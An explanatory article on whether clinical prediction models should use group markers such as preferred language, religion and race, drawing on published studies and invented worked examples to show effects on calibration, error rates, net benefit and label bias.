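# Language, Religion and Other Sensitive Group Markers as Predictors in Clinical Models

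## What group markers are and how they enter a clinical model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that estimates a patient's chance of having or developing a condition or outcome. Hospitals use such models to decide which patients need closer watching or a phone call after they go home. The records behind the models often contain group markers, which are recorded fields or words that show which social group a patient belongs to, such as preferred language, religion or ethnicity. A group marker can make predictions more accurate, because groups differ in their health and in the care they get. It can also carry old inequalities into new decisions, or make a model depend on one hospital's practices. Anyone who builds or buys a model has to decide whether to keep the marker, which depends first on what it measures and how it got into the data.

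### Three routes into a model

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman is in hospital with heart failure. At registration, a clerk typed "Tamil" under preferred language and "Hindu" under religion. Overnight, a nurse wrote that the patient's daughter was interpreting and that the ward should book a telephone interpreter. Before the patient goes home, a model estimates the chance that she will be back in hospital within 30 days.

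The most direct way for group markers to enter a model is through coded fields, when a developer includes the language and religion columns along with age and blood tests. In *A three-step approach for the derivation and validation of high-performing predictive models*, AbdelRahman, Zhang and colleagues (2014) included religion, but not language, among their candidate predictors of readmission, using 2,787 heart-failure hospitalizations at the University of Utah. The religion field had nearly thirty possible values, including both "Islamic" and "Muslim", as well as "Missing", "Not Verified" and "Unable To Answer". The team merged values that had changed over the years but meant the same thing. Even so, their largest set of complete training records held 749 hospitalizations, which is few for that many categories. A patient too sick to talk may be recorded as "Unable To Answer", in which case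 the religion column carries information about how ill the patient was on arrival.

Researchers without their own hospital data often use MIMIC, a public dataset from a Boston hospital. MIMIC-III covers 58,976 admissions and has columns for language and religion, both from the hospital's admission system. The documentation for its successor, MIMIC-IV, lists insurance, language, marital status and ethnicity as the demographic columns, but not religion.

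The second route is free text. A model that reads the nurse's note still picks up the mentions of the interpreter and the daughter, even if the developer has deleted the language column. How much it picks up depends on who wrote the note. Linares, Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusion of Language Preference in Clinical One-Liners*, studied 2,336 admissions in Boston of patients who preferred a language other than English. All of these patients had a language flag in the record, but clinicians named the language in the opening summary line of the admission note (for example, "Vietnamese-speaking female") in only 21.2% of admissions.

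Then there are proxies. A proxy is a variable that reveals group membership, or stands in for something unmeasured, without naming it. Rana, Azizul and Awan (2023), in *A step toward building a unified framework for managing AI bias*, give the standard example, a zip code that correlates with race. For the Tamil-speaking patient the proxies might include her neighborhood or a line for interpreter services in the hospital's billing records. So a marker-blind model, one trained without the marker as an input, may still have a good idea of who is who. A marker-aware model has the marker among its inputs. (For race, the literature says race-blind and race-aware.)

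A group marker can itself be a proxy. *Association of English language proficiency and breast cancer oncologic outcomes* (Ravella, Boe and colleagues, 2026) compared 692 breast cancer patients who preferred a language other than English with 2,076 similar patients who preferred English, all treated at one New York cancer center where interpreters were available. After ten years, 63% of the patients who preferred another language were alive without recurrence, compared with 71% of those who preferred English. The rate of recurrence or death was 26% higher in the non-English group, but the difference shrank to 8%, which could be due to chance, when the researchers adjusted for race, ethnicity, marital status, religion and insurance. They interpreted preferred language as a marker of several overlapping barriers to communication and access, many of which aren't in the medical record. A model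 that included preferred language would also be using it as a stand-in for those unrecorded barriers.

### How a model learns, and how to read its results

Developers train a model on data from past patients. For each patient, they supply inputs, the information known at the time of prediction, and a label, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. Training adjusts the model until its risk estimates fit the labels as well as possible. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, recommends that developers state the outcome, the target population and the intended purpose, since a risk estimate means little without them.

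The label may differ from what happened to the patient. If it comes from one hospital's admission records, a patient who fell ill again and went to a different hospital counts as a success. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) gives another example, the use of pain medication prescriptions as a proxy for patients' pain. Label bias occurs when such errors differ in size or direction between groups.

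Historical bias is unequal treatment or conditions in the past that the training data record accurately and a model then learns. It is a separate problem, and better record-keeping won't fix it. Suppose a hospital rarely arranged follow-up visits for patients who needed an interpreter, and more of them came back as a result. The labels would all be correct, and a model would learn from them that these patients return more often, but not that the hospital could have prevented it.

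The table below shows 1,000 invented patients and a model that flags anyone with an estimated risk of 25% or more.

| | Prefer English | Prefer another language |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
| Returned within 30 days | 160 (20%) | 60 (30%) |
| Average predicted risk | 20% | 14% |
| Returned, with a flag | 120 | 30 |
| Returned, without a flag | 40 | 30 |
| Did not return, with a flag | 96 | 7 |
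| Did not return, without a flag | 544 | 133 |
| False negative rate | 25% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 5% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the right-hand column would not change that group's AUROC. Here AUROC is 0.88 in both groups, and a developer who checked nothing else would see no problem.

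Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk will have the outcome. For patients who prefer English, the average prediction matches the observed rate. For the others, the model predicts an average of 14%, but 30% come back. Pooling the two groups makes the gap look mild, at about 19% predicted against 22% observed, because the English-preferring group is larger. Comparing averages is also a crude check. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends a calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risk across the whole range.

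The low scores cause harm when a threshold determines which patients the model flags. The false negative rate, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses, is 30 out of 60 for the second group. The false positive rate, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags, is 7 out of 140, so the second group looks better off on this measure. Whether that is an advantage depends on what a flag brings. If it brings a helpful phone call, the group with fewer false alarms also gets fewer calls.

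Net benefit puts the two kinds of error on one scale. If clinicians would act at a risk threshold *t*, it equals the share of all patients correctly flagged, minus the share falsely flagged times *t*/(1 − *t*). Clinicians who act at 25% accept three false flags for each correct one, so a false flag counts a third as much as a correct one. In the invented hospital, that gives 0.150 − 0.103 × ⅓, or about 0.116. Flagging everybody would give 0.220 − 0.780 × ⅓, or −0.04, which is worse than having no model. Net benefit doesn't show who bears the errors, so the columns have to stay separate.

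### Sensitive, protected, or merely revealing

Rana and colleagues complain that writers on fairness use "sensitive" and "protected" almost interchangeably. They define a sensitive attribute as a human characteristic that deserves special consideration for social, ethical, legal or personal reasons, and a protected attribute as one that regulation or an organization's own policy forbids it to use in a decision. Their list of examples includes religion and "national extraction" but not language, though few patients would regard language as neutral information if it affected their care. The law protects different characteristics in different countries and settings.

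A proxy for a group marker need not be sensitive in itself. People don't usually consider a zip code private, but it can reveal group membership. How much it reveals may vary by city, from a great deal to almost nothing.

### What the language and religion fields measure

"Language" can mean three different things about a patient. Preferred language is the language the patient would choose for talking about health care. English proficiency is how well the patient speaks and understands English. Need for an interpreter depends on the conversation and on who else is in the room. The Tamil-speaking patient might describe her breathlessness quite well in English and still want to use Tamil when deciding about surgery. She doesn't need an interpreter if her doctor speaks Tamil.

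*Electronic Health Record Data Collection Practices to Advance Standardization and Interoperability* (Heaney-Huls, Shams and colleagues, 2025) reports that health care organizations know neither preferred language nor proficiency alone identifies who needs an interpreter, so they tend to ask about interpreters separately. *Language assistance for limited English proficiency patients in a public ED* (Taira and Orue, 2019) describes an emergency department where registration workers asked both questions, but a new record system then hid the answers from clinicians. Researchers are less careful about these distinctions. *The Impact of Limited English Proficiency on Healthcare Access and Outcomes*, a review of 137 studies, found no standard definition of limited proficiency, and some studies used need for an interpreter in its place.

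The size of a language group depends on the question used to define it. Nearly 43% of Californians speak a language other than English, but only about 17% of the hospital patients in *Disparities in Rates of Inpatient Mortality and Adverse Events* gave one as their principal language for health care. The gap may arise because hospital patients differ from the general population, or because some people genuinely prefer to speak English with a doctor. Some patients may also say "English" because they fear discrimination, and a clerk could not tell that their recorded language is wrong.

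Recorded religious affiliation likewise differs from belief and practice. The code "Catholic" covers a woman who attends Mass every day and a man who hasn't been to church since he was baptized as a baby. *A Cross-Sectional Study Conducted in the USA Examining Associations Between Religious Engagement* notes that researchers who study religion and health mostly measure engagement, such as attendance, membership and participation. A hospital's religion field usually holds a single affiliation. A finding that regular worshippers live longer therefore gives little reason to expect the affiliation code to predict survival.

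### How often the fields are missing or wrong

Most of these data come from questions a clerk asks when a patient books or arrives, or from a form the patient fills in online beforehand. Proumen, Connolly and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, point out that the clerk must remember to ask and feel comfortable asking, and the patient must be willing and able to answer. In their survey of 117 patients in New York State, race was wrong in the record for 13%, while language was right for everyone. The language result is very weak evidence that such records are accurate in general, because the survey was in English and every respondent preferred English.

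A better test comes from Toronto. Ford, Bodley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of preferred language data in a multi-hospital electronic health record*, asked 323 patients, or their substitute decision-makers, which language the patient preferred for health care and compared the answers with the record. The two agreed for 86% of patients. But for the 124 patients who preferred a language other than English (26 languages in all), the record was right only 69% of the time and listed the other 38 patients as English speakers. Only 7 of the 199 patients who preferred English were recorded as preferring another language. In an earlier audit of two other Toronto hospitals, the preferred-language field correctly identified 81% of the patients who preferred a language other than English at one hospital and 12% at the other.

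Errors like these blur the difference between groups. At the Toronto error rates, 62 of the 200 patients who prefer another language in the invented group of 1,000 would be recorded as preferring English, and 24 of the 800 English speakers as preferring another language. If the errors are unrelated to who returns, the recorded return rates become 20.7% for English and 28.5% for other languages, so a true gap of 10 points looks like 8. Ford and colleagues also conclude that research on preferred language probably understates the differences. They found signs that the record was less accurate for men and for younger patients, though those estimates are uncertain. If errors cluster in patients whose risk is unusual, the recorded gap could be too small or too large.

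The religion field is often empty. In *Identifying social factors amongst older individuals in linked electronic health records* (2017), Jain, van Hoek and colleagues searched the primary care records and linked hospital data of 591,037 people aged 65 and over in England. They found a religion code for 2% to 3% of them and an ethnicity code for about 80%. They suspected that family doctors were more likely to record a minority faith, which would make the few existing codes unrepresentative. At the New York cancer center, religion was unknown for only 4.3% of patients. A model trained there would have almost no religion data to use in an English general practice. These figures measure only how often the field was filled in, not whether patients would agree with the entry.

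*Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* found that, among 5.86 million American primary care patients, race and ethnicity were missing for 19.3% and contradicted census data for 8.0%. *Demographic Variables (Static)*, the data dictionary for a hospital prediction dataset from Ontario, lists language and religion fields, with the note "Data may be unreliable" for language.

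### Why the evidence is mostly about race

There is little direct evidence on language and religion. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, screened 11,133 papers and included 467. Of these, 261 (55.9%) examined race or ethnicity, 241 examined sex or gender and 141 examined age. Far fewer examined language, which also ranked below socioeconomic status, skin tone, location and health condition. Religion appeared once. Only 62 papers (13.3%) stated explicitly whether the model used such attributes as predictors.

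Missing data can't fully explain why fairness tests leave out language. MIMIC-IV has a language column, but in *MIMIC-IF*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021) tested models of hospital death for fairness by ethnicity, gender, marital status, age and insurance, not language. Race is also poorly covered in the models that get the most attention. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on heart disease and COVID-19 risk. Sixteen used race or ethnicity as an input, and none reported a fairness metric, such as a comparison of false negative rates between groups.

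Anyone asking about language or religion therefore has to rely on studies of race. This is reasonable for understanding how a model uses these markers, since race and language both enter training as sets of categories that correlate with the label. The categories also overlap. The usual definition of ethnicity, which Rountree and colleagues follow, includes shared language and religion but not biology. In the Boston study, about 61% of patients were Hispanic and about 61% preferred Spanish, and Linares and colleagues dropped race and ethnicity from their analysis because they could not separate them from language.

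The overlap varies by place, though. In the New York study, 53% of the patients who preferred a language other than English were White, and Russian was the most common of these languages after Spanish. We can learn little about these patients from a result about Black and White patients.

A hospital can also respond to a patient's language immediately by calling an interpreter, an option with no obvious counterpart for race. How much an interpreter matters depends on which languages the staff speak. Among patients who spoke languages other than Spanish, the odds that the notes documented an interpreter were about three times as high when Boston clinicians named the patient's language in the summary line as when they didn't. For Spanish speakers there was no difference, perhaps because more of the clinicians spoke Spanish.

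The analogy with race is even weaker for religion. Affiliation can change, and any effect religion has on health may come through beliefs and habits that the code doesn't record. Race studies can make it plausible that a model would pick up unequal care through a religion field, but they can't be used to estimate how much a code recorded for one patient in forty would add to a prediction.

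## How a group marker can make predictions more accurate

A group marker improves a prediction when patients who look alike on every other input have different risks and the marker separates them. For example, among 1,000 patients whose records are otherwise identical, 800 might belong to a group with a true risk of 10% and 200 to a group with a true risk of 20%. A model without the marker can do no better than predict the average risk for everyone, which is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. If doctors treat patients with a predicted risk of 15% or more, they treat nobody, including the 200 patients whose true risk is 20%. A model with the marker predicts 10% for the first group and 20% for the second, so the doctors treat those 200.

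The marker-blind model predicts 120 events among the 1,000 patients and 120 happen, so its calibration looks perfect unless it is checked within each group. Adding the marker raises AUROC from 0.50 to only 0.58, but it raises net benefit from zero to 0.040 − 0.160 × 0.15/0.85, or about 0.012. This is equivalent to 12 extra correct flags per 1,000 patients without any false ones. The gain depends on the threshold lying between the two groups' true risks. At a threshold of 5% both models would flag everyone, and at 25% neither would flag anyone, so the marker would not change anyone's care.

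Groups can differ in risk because their members follow different practices that affect the outcome, carry different inherited variants, or have different exposures that are missing from the record. They can also differ because staff measure the model's inputs better in one group than in another.

### A religious practice that changes the outcome

Jehovah's Witnesses refuse transfusions of red cells, plasma, platelets and white cells, even when refusal could kill them. According to *Everyday Cardiac Surgery in Jehovah's Witnesses of Typically Advanced Age* (2023), they also refuse to store their own blood before an operation. They generally accept cell salvage, in which a machine collects the blood lost in surgery and returns it, as long as the blood stays in a closed loop with the body.

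A tear in the main artery near the heart is an emergency, and repairing it leads to massive bleeding in about a fifth of patients. Surgeons can estimate the risk of death with EuroSCORE II, a general score for heart surgery, or with the GERAADA score, which comes from a German registry of these tears. *A Comprehensive Review of Acute Type A Aortic Dissection* (2025) calls both scores unreliable for Jehovah's Witnesses, who generally refuse transfusions, and warns that they may underestimate the risk. It attributes this to the transfusion variables that such scores often include, but it lists no such variable for either score. A simpler explanation is that the developers fitted both scores to patients who could nearly all receive blood if they needed it.

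The review also cites a study of severe anemia in which 20.4% of patients who refused transfusion died, compared with 1.9% of those who received it. These patients were already dangerously short of red cells, so the gap doesn't apply to every Witness who has an operation. The marker changes how much risk a low hemoglobin level carries, rather than adding a fixed amount, because doctors can correct the level with a transfusion only in patients who accept one. The Auckland Anaemia Mortality Risk Score uses ordinary clinical facts such as age, weight, heart disease and hemoglobin on admission to sort severely anemic Witnesses into four groups, with death rates from 4% to 83%, whereas a model based only on religion would predict the same risk for all of them.

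Being a Jehovah's Witness may predict very little when a hospital prepares for the patient's refusal of blood transfusions. *Coronary artery bypass grafting in Jehovah's Witness patients* (Nakano, Mota Filho and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 Witnesses who had first-time bypass surgery in São Paulo with 78 similar patients of the same surgeon. None of the Witnesses died within 30 days, while three of the others did. Ten of the Witnesses had received iron or a hormone that stimulates red cell production before surgery, while none of the comparison patients had. Cell salvage was available for all 26 Witnesses but only 43 of the 78 others. The Witnesses lost an average of 242 milliliters of blood, compared with 383 for the others. Zero deaths among 26 people is compatible with a true death rate of around 10%, so the study can't show that the surgery is equally safe for Witnesses. But it suggests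 that a model trained on emergencies would greatly overestimate the added risk of being a Witness for low-risk patients in a hospital like this one.

A patient's recorded religion is also an imperfect guide to which treatments they will accept. *Evans Syndrome in a Jehovah's Witness*, a case report on a blood disorder, notes that practicing Witnesses differ in which blood products they accept and that doctors should ask each patient. A field recording the answer would be more informative to a model than the religion field.

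People with diabetes who fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan can develop dangerously low blood sugar if they take insulin or pills that make the body release it. A "Muslim" code could help a model predict low blood sugar during that month. But the model would overestimate the risk for Muslims with diabetes who don't fast, as Islamic teaching allows for people who are ill. Ramadan also starts about 11 days earlier each year, so a model that learned the pattern by calendar month would soon predict the risk for the wrong weeks. Asking patients whether they plan to fast would avoid both problems.

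### Inherited variants

Harmful variants in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. About one in 40 people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent carries such a variant, usually one of three specific ones, compared with roughly one in 300 to 500 people in the general population. Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry therefore raises the odds of finding a variant about tenfold, even before a doctor asks about family history.

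Even so, 39 of every 40 people in the group don't carry one of these variants. A model that slightly raised the predicted cancer risk of everyone in the group because of their ancestry would be right on average but wrong about nearly every individual, since carriers face a much higher risk than the average and everyone else a slightly lower one. The marker is more useful for deciding whom to test. Once the test result is in the record, ancestry adds almost no information about these variants.

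The religion field captures this information poorly because the genetic variants follow descent. A convert may be recorded as "Jewish" without having Jewish ancestry, while a secular person with that ancestry may have no religion recorded. Preferred language is even less useful, except where it tracks descent.

### Exposures that nobody recorded

Most clinical records contain little information about a patient's housing, working conditions, past access to care or experience of discrimination. If these factors affect health and differ between groups, a group marker captures part of their effect, as preferred language may have done in the New York breast cancer study.

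A recent model shows how hard it can be to tell whether a group marker is worth keeping. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 6,940 patients of the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Within three years, 35.9% of the Black patients and 20.7% of the White patients developed heart disease, a stroke or related condition, or heart failure. The team had no usable data on cholesterol or kidney function, or on how long, how heavily or by what route people had used drugs. Their procedure for discarding inputs that contribute too little kept eight, including Black race and Hispanic ethnicity.

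After adjustment for the other inputs, Black patients had 1.11 times the odds of an event (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.27). Most of the 15-point gap between Black and White patients had disappeared, presumably because age, blood pressure, medication, smoking and type of drug already accounted for it, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Harris and colleagues kept race in the model anyway. They calculated that without it, the model would underestimate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points.

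That figure comes from deleting the race term from the finished equation and leaving everything else unchanged. A developer who dropped race would normally retrain the model, and because 59% of the patients were Black, the new baseline would rise to absorb much of the difference. A rough calculation from the published coefficient suggests that the retrained model's estimates would still be about 1 point too low for Black patients and too high by a similar amount for everyone else. The team didn't report an ablation for race alone, which would have measured race's contribution directly by retraining the model without it.

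The team kept race but dropped Hispanic ethnicity and sex, and AUROC stayed at 0.73. This is weak evidence that ethnicity didn't matter, because only 295 patients were Hispanic, too few to change the overall AUROC much. Their estimated odds of the outcome were 0.75 times those of other patients, which is further from 1 than the odds ratio for Black race. If that estimate is right (its confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 1.05), the simplified model overstates a typical Hispanic patient's risk by five or six percentage points, a bigger error than the one the team kept race to avoid.

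The American Heart Association's general risk equations leave out race and offer an optional index of deprivation by zip code. Harris and colleagues object that a neighborhood average may not fit an individual resident. The objection is fair, but it also applies to racial averages.

The mechanism could work for religion as well as language. In Utah, for instance, a Latter-day Saint code might be a proxy for low tobacco and alcohol use if the record is vague about both. The benefit would shrink once the patient's smoking status was recorded accurately.

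### Inputs that mean less in one group

A marker can also help when it has no direct connection with the disease, by letting the model adjust how much weight it gives another input. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested this with family history of colorectal cancer. They used a survey of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States. Of the participants, 69% were Black, and most had joined through community health centers. Black participants developed the disease slightly more often than White participants (1.5% against 1.3% over ten years), but a smaller share reported an affected relative (5.9% against 8.4%), and a larger share said they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%).

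A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but did not change them among Black participants. The race-blind model had to apply the same 26% increase to everyone who reported one, which was too small for White participants and too large for Black participants. The race-aware model could adjust for each group separately, and it raised the odds by 80% for White participants with a family history and by 2% for Black participants with one. Among people who reported no family history, it gave Black participants 38% higher odds than White participants.

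Adding race to the model raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613, but it improved calibration for both Black and White participants. The race-blind model had underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race also changed who would be screened first, raising the share of Black participants in the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

Zink and colleagues attribute much of this to poorer reporting of family history among Black participants. Their result persisted when they added education, income and insurance, which makes it less likely that race was just a proxy for those. But under-reporting can't easily explain an effect of zero. Suppose 12% of Black participants really had an affected relative, twice the share who reported one, and that such a relative raised their odds by the same 74%. About 6% of those who reported no family history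 would then actually have one. That would raise the comparison group's risk only slightly, and the apparent increase in odds would still be about 66%. Mistaken reports of a relative's cancer would weaken the link much more, and chance may also have contributed.

Some evidence also points the other way. In *Family history of prostate and colorectal cancer and risk of colorectal cancer* (2017), which used data from the Women's Health Initiative, Black women with a family history appeared to have a higher risk of colorectal cancer than White women. The analysis included only 98 cases among Black women, too few for a formal test. Still, a developer would be unwise to copy the correction from the southeastern survey into a model for other patients.

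The gap in the data is larger for language, and nobody seems to have tested the correction. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients aged 25 to 60 in two health systems. In Utah, the family history section mentioned cancer for 40.0% of patients who preferred English and about 18% of those who preferred Spanish. In New York, the figures were 31.1% and 15.1%. Entries for patients who preferred Spanish were also less likely to specify the relative or the type of cancer.

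If equal shares of the two Utah groups had relatives with cancer, and the English speakers' records were complete, then about 27% of the Spanish speakers with no entry would have an unrecorded family history. Either assumption could be wrong, but the calculation shows why a model should treat a blank as weaker evidence of no family history for Spanish speakers than for English speakers. A model might learn to do this if it included preferred language and allowed the weight of family history to vary with it.

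The reasons for the gap are unknown. Chavez-Yenter and colleagues suggest that family histories taken through an interpreter may be less thorough, but they also mention patients' knowledge of their relatives' illnesses and cultural norms about discussing disease. They searched only the structured fields, so some histories may be recorded only in the notes. The pattern also varied by language and site. In Utah, patients whose preferred language was recorded as "other" had a cancer history on file as often as English speakers did, while in New York their rate was much closer to that of Spanish speakers.

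The missing entries already affect care. Both health systems run a program that searches family histories for patients who may need genetic evaluation for inherited cancer. The patients it identifies are more likely to prefer English than the patients whose histories it searches. Adding preferred language to a risk model might partly compensate for the missing entries, but the program needs the family history itself, which only a better interview can supply.

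### What race did to the errors in one cancer model

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) compared models with and without race and ethnicity as predictors. They followed 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at Kaiser Permanente Southern California between 2008 and 2013. Doctors could use such a model to decide how closely to watch each patient for a recurrence.

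Khor and colleagues built four models with the same clinical inputs. The first left out race and ethnicity. The second added them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The third let them alter the effect of every input, and the fourth was a set of separate models, one for each group. The team tested each model on patients held out of training and counted errors at a threshold of 5%, which is low because missing a recurrence is much worse than an unnecessary test.

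The table compares the first two models, with the race-blind figure before the race-aware one. Net benefit is shown as a percentage of what a perfect model would achieve.

| | Recurrence within 3 years | AUROC | False negative rate | False positive rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 11.2% | 0.75 / 0.75 | 7.2% / 7.3% | 68.2% / 69.9% | 65.4 / 64.6 |
| White | 9.5% | 0.76 / 0.76 | 3.1% / 7.9% | 69.1% / 64.1% | 62.7 / 60.4 |
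| Black | 13.8% | 0.79 / 0.76 | 8.3% / 7.0% | 65.0% / 74.9% | 72.5 / 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 0.72 / 0.71 | 12.0% / 9.2% | 70.0% / 75.7% | 65.2 / 66.2 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 0.72 / 0.71 | 10.0% / 1.6% | 64.4% / 81.9% | 65.7 / 67.5 |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race and ethnicity made the model fairer on several measures, and that simply leaving them out could lead to worse care for minority patients. Their best evidence is on calibration. The race-blind model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk Black patients, and adding race largely fixed this.

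The error rates are less clearly an improvement. Multiplying each group's rate by its number of recurrences gives rough counts of missed recurrences, which rose from about 7 to about 17 among White patients and fell from about 27 to about 18 among everyone else. The total hardly changed, so at this threshold the marker mostly moved the errors from one set of patients to another. The drop among Asian and Pacific Islander patients, from 10.0% to 1.6%, is a difference of about five people.

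For Black patients, the race-aware model correctly flagged roughly one more recurrence but also produced about 47 more false flags. At a 5% threshold, 19 false flags cancel out one correct flag, so net benefit fell. Net benefit rose for Hispanic patients, but giving all of them close follow-up would have produced a net benefit of 67.5, higher than any of the four models achieved. The published net benefits have no confidence intervals, and differences of a point or two may be noise.

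The two more elaborate models performed worse. AUROC fell to 0.73 overall, and to 0.68 for Hispanic patients and for Asian and Pacific Islander patients. The Asian and Pacific Islander group had 490 patients and about 60 recurrences, too few to estimate a separate set of effects for that group. The two models made false negative rates more equal across groups, but partly by missing more recurrences among White patients.

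These results concern race and ethnicity, although Kaiser had assigned some patients' race and ethnicity partly from their preferred language. A language field would plausibly shift errors too, since adding any marker that raises one group's predicted risk leads to more flags for that group, and usually to fewer missed cases and more false alarms. The effect sizes can't be applied to other markers, however. A religion field with nearly thirty values, like the one in Utah, would also run into the problem of small groups much sooner.

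### When the marker adds little

de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, found no gain at all. They used the records of 16,159 patients in California who were starting chemotherapy or radiotherapy, and predicted which of them would receive a diagnosis of depression within a month. AUROC was 0.74 with race and ethnicity and 0.74 without. Calibration didn't improve either, although the model underestimated risk for Black patients and overestimated it for Asian patients.

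One likely reason is that the model already included much better predictors. Of the patients who later received a diagnosis, 43% had taken antidepressants before, compared with 13% of the others. The patients who received a diagnosis were also about six times as likely to have a previous depression diagnosis on record. With these facts in the model, race and ethnicity may have added little to its predictions.

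Other inputs can also act as proxies for the marker. Suppose that in the invented group of 1,000 patients, one insurance plan covers 160 of the 200 higher-risk patients and 80 of the other 800. A model that uses the insurance plan but not the marker will estimate a risk of 16.7% for people on the plan and 10.5% for everyone else. At the 15% threshold, doctors now treat most of the higher-risk group, along with 80 people who don't need it. Net benefit is about 0.005, around 40% of what the marker would have added. With several such proxies, the marker might add almost nothing.

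The other likely reason in the depression study is a lack of data. Only 422 of the patients were Black, and fewer than 20 of them received a diagnosis. The best-performing type of model shrinks weakly supported effects toward zero, which may have hidden a real difference. The label is a further problem because it records diagnoses, and de Hond and colleagues point out that doctors often miss depression in people with cancer.

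An unchanged AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a marker has no effect. In Khor and colleagues' data, the AUROC stayed at 0.75 while about ten missed recurrences shifted from one set of patients to another. The evidence is even weaker when the group is small. If a religion code applies to one patient in forty, it could be decisive for those patients' predictions and still hardly change a figure averaged over everyone.

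Looking at a small group separately only helps if it contains enough people. Suppose a hospital has 40 patients who prefer Tamil and four of them return within 30 days. The observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. A model can't learn much from so few patients. Combining Tamil with other languages under "other" would give it more patients, but would also mix people whose risks may have little in common.

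## How past unequal care is learned through a group marker

The gains described so far depend on the labels being right. A clinical model learns to predict the recorded outcome, and a disease only enters the record if the patient has it and somebody finds it and writes it down. Leaving false diagnoses aside:

chance of a recorded outcome = chance of the true outcome × chance that it is detected and recorded

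The recorded rate of a diagnosis is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases that staff detect. Either can differ between groups, and the records contain only the product. If 12% of a group have a diagnosis on record, the true rate could be 12% with staff detecting every case, or 20% with staff detecting 60% of cases.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients who each have a 20% risk of some disease. Staff detect 90% of cases among the 800 patients who prefer English and 60% among the 200 who prefer another language, so the recorded rates are 18% and 12%. A marker-aware model predicts those rates. A marker-blind model predicts the overall average for everyone, 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 12% = 16.8%. Both models underestimate everyone's risk, but for patients who prefer another language, the marker-blind model is 3.2 points too low and the marker-aware model is 8 points too low. For patients who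 prefer English, the marker-blind model is slightly less accurate (3.2 points too low instead of 2).

If doctors offer a preventive treatment to patients with a predicted risk of at least 15%, all 1,000 patients should get it, but the 200 who prefer another language won't because the marker-aware model predicts a risk below 15% for them.

| | Marker-aware | Marker-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, prefer English | 18% | 16.8% |
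| Predicted risk, prefer another language | 12% | 16.8% |
| AUROC, recorded outcomes | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Net benefit at 15%, recorded outcomes | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| AUROC, true outcomes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Net benefit at 15%, true outcomes | 0.047 | 0.059 |

Every check against the records favors the marker-aware model, even though it is the wrong one. It has the higher AUROC and net benefit, and it looks perfectly calibrated in both groups. The marker-blind model seems to overestimate risk for patients who prefer another language, predicting 16.8% when the recorded rate is 12%, and a developer would normally take that as a reason to put the marker back. Testing on held-out patients doesn't reveal the problem, because the same staff recorded their outcomes with the same gaps.

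Including the marker is the mistake here, unlike in the omission example, where dropping it hid a real difference in risk. The groups here differ only in how often their disease is detected. In both situations, the recorded rates differ between groups and the model fits better with the marker, so a developer needs outside information, such as a study that tested everybody, to tell the two situations apart. The mistake can also get worse over time. If a high score leads to a diagnostic test and the model uses the marker, the group whose disease already goes unnoticed will get fewer tests, and next year's records will show a bigger difference.

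### When leaving the marker out helps

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) identified a condition under which a model does better without an extra input. If, among patients who are alike on all the other inputs, the extra input correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other, developers should leave it out. For a model in which the input has a linear effect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that leaving it out can't increase the average squared error on the true outcome. It is also enough that the input doesn't correlate with the true outcome, as in the invented hospital, where the average squared error is 10.2 squared percentage points without the marker and 16 with it.

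Opposite correlations are less strange than they sound. Imagine two patients who each have three asthma attacks on record. One belongs to a group whose attacks often go unrecorded, so she has probably had more than three and is at higher risk of another. But her next attack is also less likely to reach the record, so adding the group marker will tend to lower her score. (The original example is about arrests in heavily policed neighborhoods.)

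Removing the marker is guaranteed to improve predictions when the condition holds, but the marker can also do harm when it doesn't. Suppose the true risk among patients who prefer another language were 19% instead of 20%. The true and recorded differences would then be in the same direction, and the marker-blind model would still be closer to the truth overall. If their true risk were 30%, the recorded rate would be 18% in both groups and the marker would appear to have no predictive value, although both models would be 12 points too low for patients who prefer another language. At 40%, the marker-aware model would be better, although it would predict only 24% for that group.

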